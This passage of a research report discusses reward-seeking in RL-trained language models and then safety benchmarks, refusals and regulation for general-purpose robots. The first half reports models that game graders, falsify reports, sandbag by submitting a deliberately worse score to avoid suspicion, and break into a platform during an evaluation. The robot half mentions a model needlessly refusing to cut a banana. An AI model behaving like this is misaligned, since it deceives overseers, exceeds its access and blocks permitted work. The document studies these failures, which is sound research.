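The late checkpoint sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and followed the grader anyway. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

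The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behavior, cutting the rate to 9%. One natural interpretation is that the late checkpoint already acted as if its grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect this is because all the documents discuss promises and honesty, which could encourage honest behavior whatever the grader is said to reward.

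A model's written reasoning may not reveal all of its reward-seeking. In a separate set of tests designed to reveal this behavior, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but did what the grader would reward in 39% to 42%. In one case, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

### Other explanations for the trend

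The gaps between other parties stayed comparatively flat, so later checkpoints probably don't just learn more from the documents in general. It is harder to rule out that documents about graders came to affect the model more than documents about users or EU law, because by late in the run it had much more experience with graders.

The model could also treat the grader as evidence of what OpenAI really wants. The documents were written to prevent this by stating that the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. But a model might still trust what the company rewards over what its leaders say, just as employees sometimes learn more about a company's priorities from its bonuses than from its mission statement. Such a model would be easier to correct than one that pursued high scores for their own sake, though in these tests both would break the promise.

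The experiment also can't show whether scoring well is the model's final aim or a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both cases.

All the checkpoints came from one run, which is the biggest limitation for the question of variety. The late checkpoint had more practice than the early one and was probably more capable, and the experiment didn't compare narrow training with broad training. The results are good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during RL on a language model. They are consistent with the prediction that variety encourages it, but also with the possibility that only the amount of RL matters.

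They also do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, since these checkpoints had no safety training. But similar reasoning has appeared in other developers' models. Højmark and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. In another case, a Claude Mythos model accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

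Agents' interest in how they are scored can also cause harm outside a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

### Why the CoinRun remedy may fail

Moving the coin worked in CoinRun because running right no longer earned the reward on the changed levels. Adding levels doesn't work this way against a reward-seeker. If the grader is accurate, a competent reward-seeker does what the developer wants on every level and earns full reward, so no level distinguishes it from an agent with the intended goal. If the grader is flawed, the two agents behave differently, but the reward-seeker earns more.

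More varied training can therefore correct one kind of wrong goal while leaving another unchanged or strengthening it. Better graders would help by giving reward-seeking lower scores relative to doing the task. But they wouldn't remove a habit the agent already had or determine what it does when nobody is grading.

Safety tests have the same weakness. A reward-seeker that recognizes a test has a reason to give the answers its developers want, and training it on its failures may only teach it what that test rewards. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking for reward-seeking during training, when developers can still compare checkpoints.

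Some researchers try to change what a successful exploit teaches a model. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so a model that does so is following instructions. They hope RL will then strengthen obedience instead of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues report that this has partly helped but can still have unwanted effects. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, doubts that anyone can yet predict which of the two motives the training will strengthen. The model might keep seeking reward and only learn in which environments to do it.

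Puria is also wary of removing general knowledge about graders from a model's training data, though removing details of specific training environments and tests seems more promising to Puria. Models now tend to follow automated graders to the letter, and they may be less literal with people partly because they can tell the two apart. A model that knew less about graders could lose that distinction and take people's requests just as literally. Puria presents this as a possible outcome, not the most likely one.

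## Safety of general-purpose robot policies

A model that takes requests too literally can do more damage when it controls a robot. Suppose a parent asks a household robot to tidy the living room by putting everything on the floor into the toy basket. A bottle of pills has fallen out of a handbag among the blocks, and a two-year-old is playing nearby. Even if the robot moves slowly and gently and touches no one, following the instruction exactly means putting the pills in the basket, where the child will find them.

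Most established robot safety rules would not prevent this, because engineers developed them for machines that repeat one job in one place.

### Fences, distances and forces

An industrial arm that welds car doors makes the same movements thousands of times a day. Its installer knows what it will handle, where it will move and who can come near, so they can work out in advance how it might hurt someone. The simplest protection is a fence with a gate that stops the arm when opened.

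Arms that share a space with people need other limits. One is a minimum distance, which in simplified form is

distance = v_person · (t_react + t_stop) + v_robot · t_react + braking distance + margin.

Here the v terms are speeds, t_react is the time the system takes to notice a person, and t_stop is the time the arm takes to stop. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 meters a second toward an arm moving at 1 meter a second. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to notice the person, and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 15 centimeters while braking, the required distance is 0.89 meters before any margin for sensor errors. Another approach allows contact but limits how hard the robot can press on each part of the body.

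A general-purpose home robot has no fixed job or known workspace, so nobody can list its hazards as they could for a robot that has both. Limits on speed and force still help, but less reliably. A force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause a deep cut if the gripper is holding a knife, which a generalist may pick up. In a small kitchen, a robot that kept 90 centimeters from everyone would spend much of its time standing still. None of these limits makes pills safe, because their danger depends on what they are and who is in the room.

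The roboticist George Pappas similarly argues in the GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* that a robot has to judge an ordinary request by its surroundings. A chatbot can usually treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous in any setting, but whether a robot can safely pour hot water depends on whether the water will go into a mug or onto someone's hand.

### ASIMOV and robot constitutions

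Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term semantic safety for common-sense constraints of this kind, which are too numerous to list. The team, at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test whether models understand them. Staging dangerous scenes with real robots would be risky, so the researchers generated most of the picture questions from ordinary photographs of homes and offices:

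1. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot.
2. An image generator made the change.
3. Gemini invented several contexts for the new picture and, for each one, instructions with good, neutral and bad results.
4. It also wrote rules that would prevent the bad results.

Context can reverse the right answer. Cutting the leg off a table with a chainsaw may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing away dinner. The researchers wrote some questions by hand that can be answered only by looking at the picture, such as whether it is safe to put a finger under a particular object. They based other questions on 2023 injury records from about 100 American hospitals. People supplied answers for about half of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set.

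The generated rules also provided material for robot constitutions, which are lists of plain-language rules placed at the start of a model's prompt. To improve a rule, a language model looks for a situation in which following it would be wrong, then amends the rule. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, could stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended version tells the robot to minimize harm.

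Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. To imitate a model that someone has corrupted, they also tested each constitution after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying the constitution. Random answers would score about 50%.

| Rules | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
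| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two rules about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules based on images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result is 84.3%, but most of the improvement over having no rules comes from the reversed test. In normal use, the same constitution reduced wrong answers only from about one in six to one in eight. The reversed test also favors constitutions, because a model without one had no rules to follow. Specific rules held up better in that test, probably because a model can apply "stay inside the fence" without judging what is good or bad. But the constitution with the best average is almost 300,000 characters long, which would slow down a robot that has to act quickly.

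Rules can also make a model too cautious. In a live demonstration, one model generated an objection to cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule protecting fragile items.

All these scores measure judgments made when the model is asked to look for danger, and the model doesn't have to act on its answer. A robot told to tidy up has to notice the pills without being asked about them and then change what it does. Sermanet and colleagues suggest a separate "safety brain" to check each command before it reaches the motors. They tested only the checking step, on seven dangerous driving situations. Gemini judged five correctly with a plain question and all seven with extra safety prompts.

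*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, a later paper by their colleagues Jindal, Kalashnikov and others, presents ASIMOV-2.0, whose questions are more specific to robots. It adds video and asks models to respect the limits of a particular robot body. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated those limits at least 30% of the time. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

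### The newest Gemini Robotics model

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, describing it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety (Parada, 2026). The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test of whether robot models resist unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google DeepMind reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, an earlier model that monitors a robot's work. The company did not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. The figure therefore doesn't show how often Gemini Robotics 2.5, which controls the arms and hands, would carry out a harmful request.

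Even a safeguard that stops 99.5% of attempts offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

EconoTimes also reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlling a humanoid's arms and hands, had a 96% success rate at picking and packing in a trial with Mercedes-Benz. This rate measures reliability rather than safety, since a failure such as a dropped part does not necessarily endanger anyone.

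Google DeepMind's robot models can also stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and that Google DeepMind hasn't tested the models on every kind of robot.

### What models did with real arms

In September 2026, the research group Robocurve tested actions directly with a benchmark called RoboHarm. Three policies controlled a pair of real robot arms and received five hazardous instructions, each repeated 20 times. The counts below come from *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

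| Policy | Trials | Refused for safety | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 0 | 6 |

Fable refused the task involving violence toward a doll in all 20 trials, but it never refused the other four tasks, where the danger came from everyday objects. MolmoAct2, a vision-language-action model, outputs movements and had no way to refuse in words. It completed the fewest tasks mainly because it lacked the skill, so a test that counted only completed harm would have ranked it safest.

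Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, repeated four of the tasks in October with six language models. Four of the models refused the doll task in most trials. On the other three tasks, no model refused more than once in 20 trials.

GPT-6 Astra completed the doll task in 17 of 20 trials in September but mostly refused it in October, on the same type of robot arm. The model may have changed, or the difference may have come from its instructions and the software connecting it to the arm. A developer who puts a model into a new robot therefore can't assume it will refuse the same tasks as before.

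Both tests were small. A model that refuses 10% of the time would have a 39% chance of refusing at most once in 20 trials. Each RoboHarm task also had only one wording, and Popular AI points out that the documentation doesn't establish whether every appliance had power. Even so, a 10% refusal rate would give the family with the pills little protection.

The tests don't show whether the models failed to identify the hazards or identified them and went ahead anyway. Researchers could find out by asking the same models to assess the same scenes for hazards before giving them control. The results would help show whether the models need better training in identifying physical hazards or training to act on the hazards they already identify.

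Researchers have gotten robots controlled by AI models to carry out harmful instructions. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes a study in which every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

### Whether larger models are safer

None of these studies compared models that differed only in size. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that the small, fast models suited to robots may not have learned enough about safety, but they didn't test this.

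The newer models in *Inspect Robots* were much more capable than their predecessors. On ordinary tasks such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 24 points higher than Opus 5. Refusals did not improve generally. GPT-6 Astra refused the doll task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but both almost always went ahead with the other three tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of smaller and faster models, mostly refused the doll task, while GPT-6 Sol did not. Training probably explains more of the variation in refusals than size does.

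There is still a good argument that broad models will be safer in the long run. A vision-language model is trained on a great deal of text about poisoning, which is missing from the training of a policy that has only learned to pick up toys. Broad models may also detect their own mistakes sooner. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model can detect spills and slips from live video during a task, and that it made significant gains on tests of following safety instructions and recognizing when people are close. A robot that detects that it has spilled the pills can stop and call a parent, while a cloned policy may continue with the motions it learned.

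The ability to correct mistakes also helps a robot finish a harmful task. GPT-6 Astra completed ten times as many RoboHarm tasks as MolmoAct2. More capability makes a robot safer only if the robot uses its knowledge of danger without being asked, and the models in these tests rarely did so unless the danger was obvious violence.

### The same fault in every home

A manufacturer can install the same policy in thousands of robots, which then share its faults. Human cleaners make different mistakes from one another, but if a drug company starts selling pills in a tin that looks like a toy, every robot with the same policy may put that tin in the toy basket. If 10,000 robots each tidied one room a day and made a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 jobs, there would be one such mistake every ten days on average, but a change in packaging could cause many at once.

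Sharing one network across robots also makes faults faster to fix, since one update can correct every robot. But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, and fine-tuning sometimes damages skills the network already had.

Users may add skills that the manufacturer has never tested. GEN-1.5 can attempt a task after a single demonstration lasting a few seconds. A hotel worker could teach a robot to carry soup without considering the risk to children in the corridor. In the European Union, a person who changes a machine in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard can take on the manufacturer's legal duties, according to Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation*. These include a full assessment of whether the machine meets the safety requirements. But it would be hard to argue that a manufacturer that advertises teaching by demonstration did not foresee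 new skills.

Testing every situation is impossible, and even testing a representative sample takes a huge number of trials. If a robot completes n independent jobs without a dangerous mistake, then with 95% confidence its rate of such mistakes is below roughly

3 / n.

To show that a robot endangers someone in fewer than one in 100,000 jobs, it would have to complete about 300,000 jobs without endangering anyone. A test of 420 jobs, the number Figure ran with Helix 2.5, could at best show a rate below about 0.7%. The result would also apply only to homes like those in the test, and it would be weaker evidence after a major update. Helix 2.5's 44% failure rate does not measure danger, because a robot can fail a job, for example by leaving a toy on the floor, without endangering anyone.

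Developers can reduce the need for testing by adding limits that the policy can't override. *Inspect Robots* passes each action through guards, which can limit a movement to a safe range or end the trial. Leet and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation without enough protection, in which GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware and the researchers had to stop.

A guard of this kind works whatever the model decides, but it can't tell pills from blocks. A second model could, although it might make the same mistakes as the first. Alternatively, the robot could put away only objects it confidently recognizes as toys and leave everything else for a person. It would tidy less, but when it misjudged an unfamiliar object, it would more often leave the object where it was.

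### Standards and law at the end of 2026

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, one for the robot and one for its installation. ISO published revisions of both in early 2025, the first full revision since 2011. They include the rules on distance and contact force, which were previously in a separate document. The revised standard treats collaboration with people as a property of the whole application, including the tool, the objects and the workspace, rather than of the robot alone. That makes sense for a factory, but a generalist robot may have hundreds of applications, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover robots in homes.

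Cutting the power stops most fixed arms safely, but it can make a humanoid fall on someone. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. It too concerns workplaces, so it would not cover robots in homes.

Benchmarks can't replace certification. Google DeepMind added another safety test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30, 2026. *ARC* argues that such a test can check a model's behavior under test conditions but doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The King's College study calls for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

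The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable hazards from a machine whose behavior will evolve after it goes on sale. The regulation applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Some older accounts give January 14, the date in the original text before a correction, according to IBF Solutions.

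The EU has delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The law that delayed them took effect on July 27, 2026. It also moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. That regulation thus becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

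Deciding which parts of a generalist perform such a function may be difficult. Software that a manufacturer relies on to stop the robot when a child comes close clearly does, but the policy that decides what goes into the toy basket may not, even though the child's safety depends on it too. The regulation's general safety requirements still apply to the whole robot, so the manufacturer would have to consider the pills anyway.
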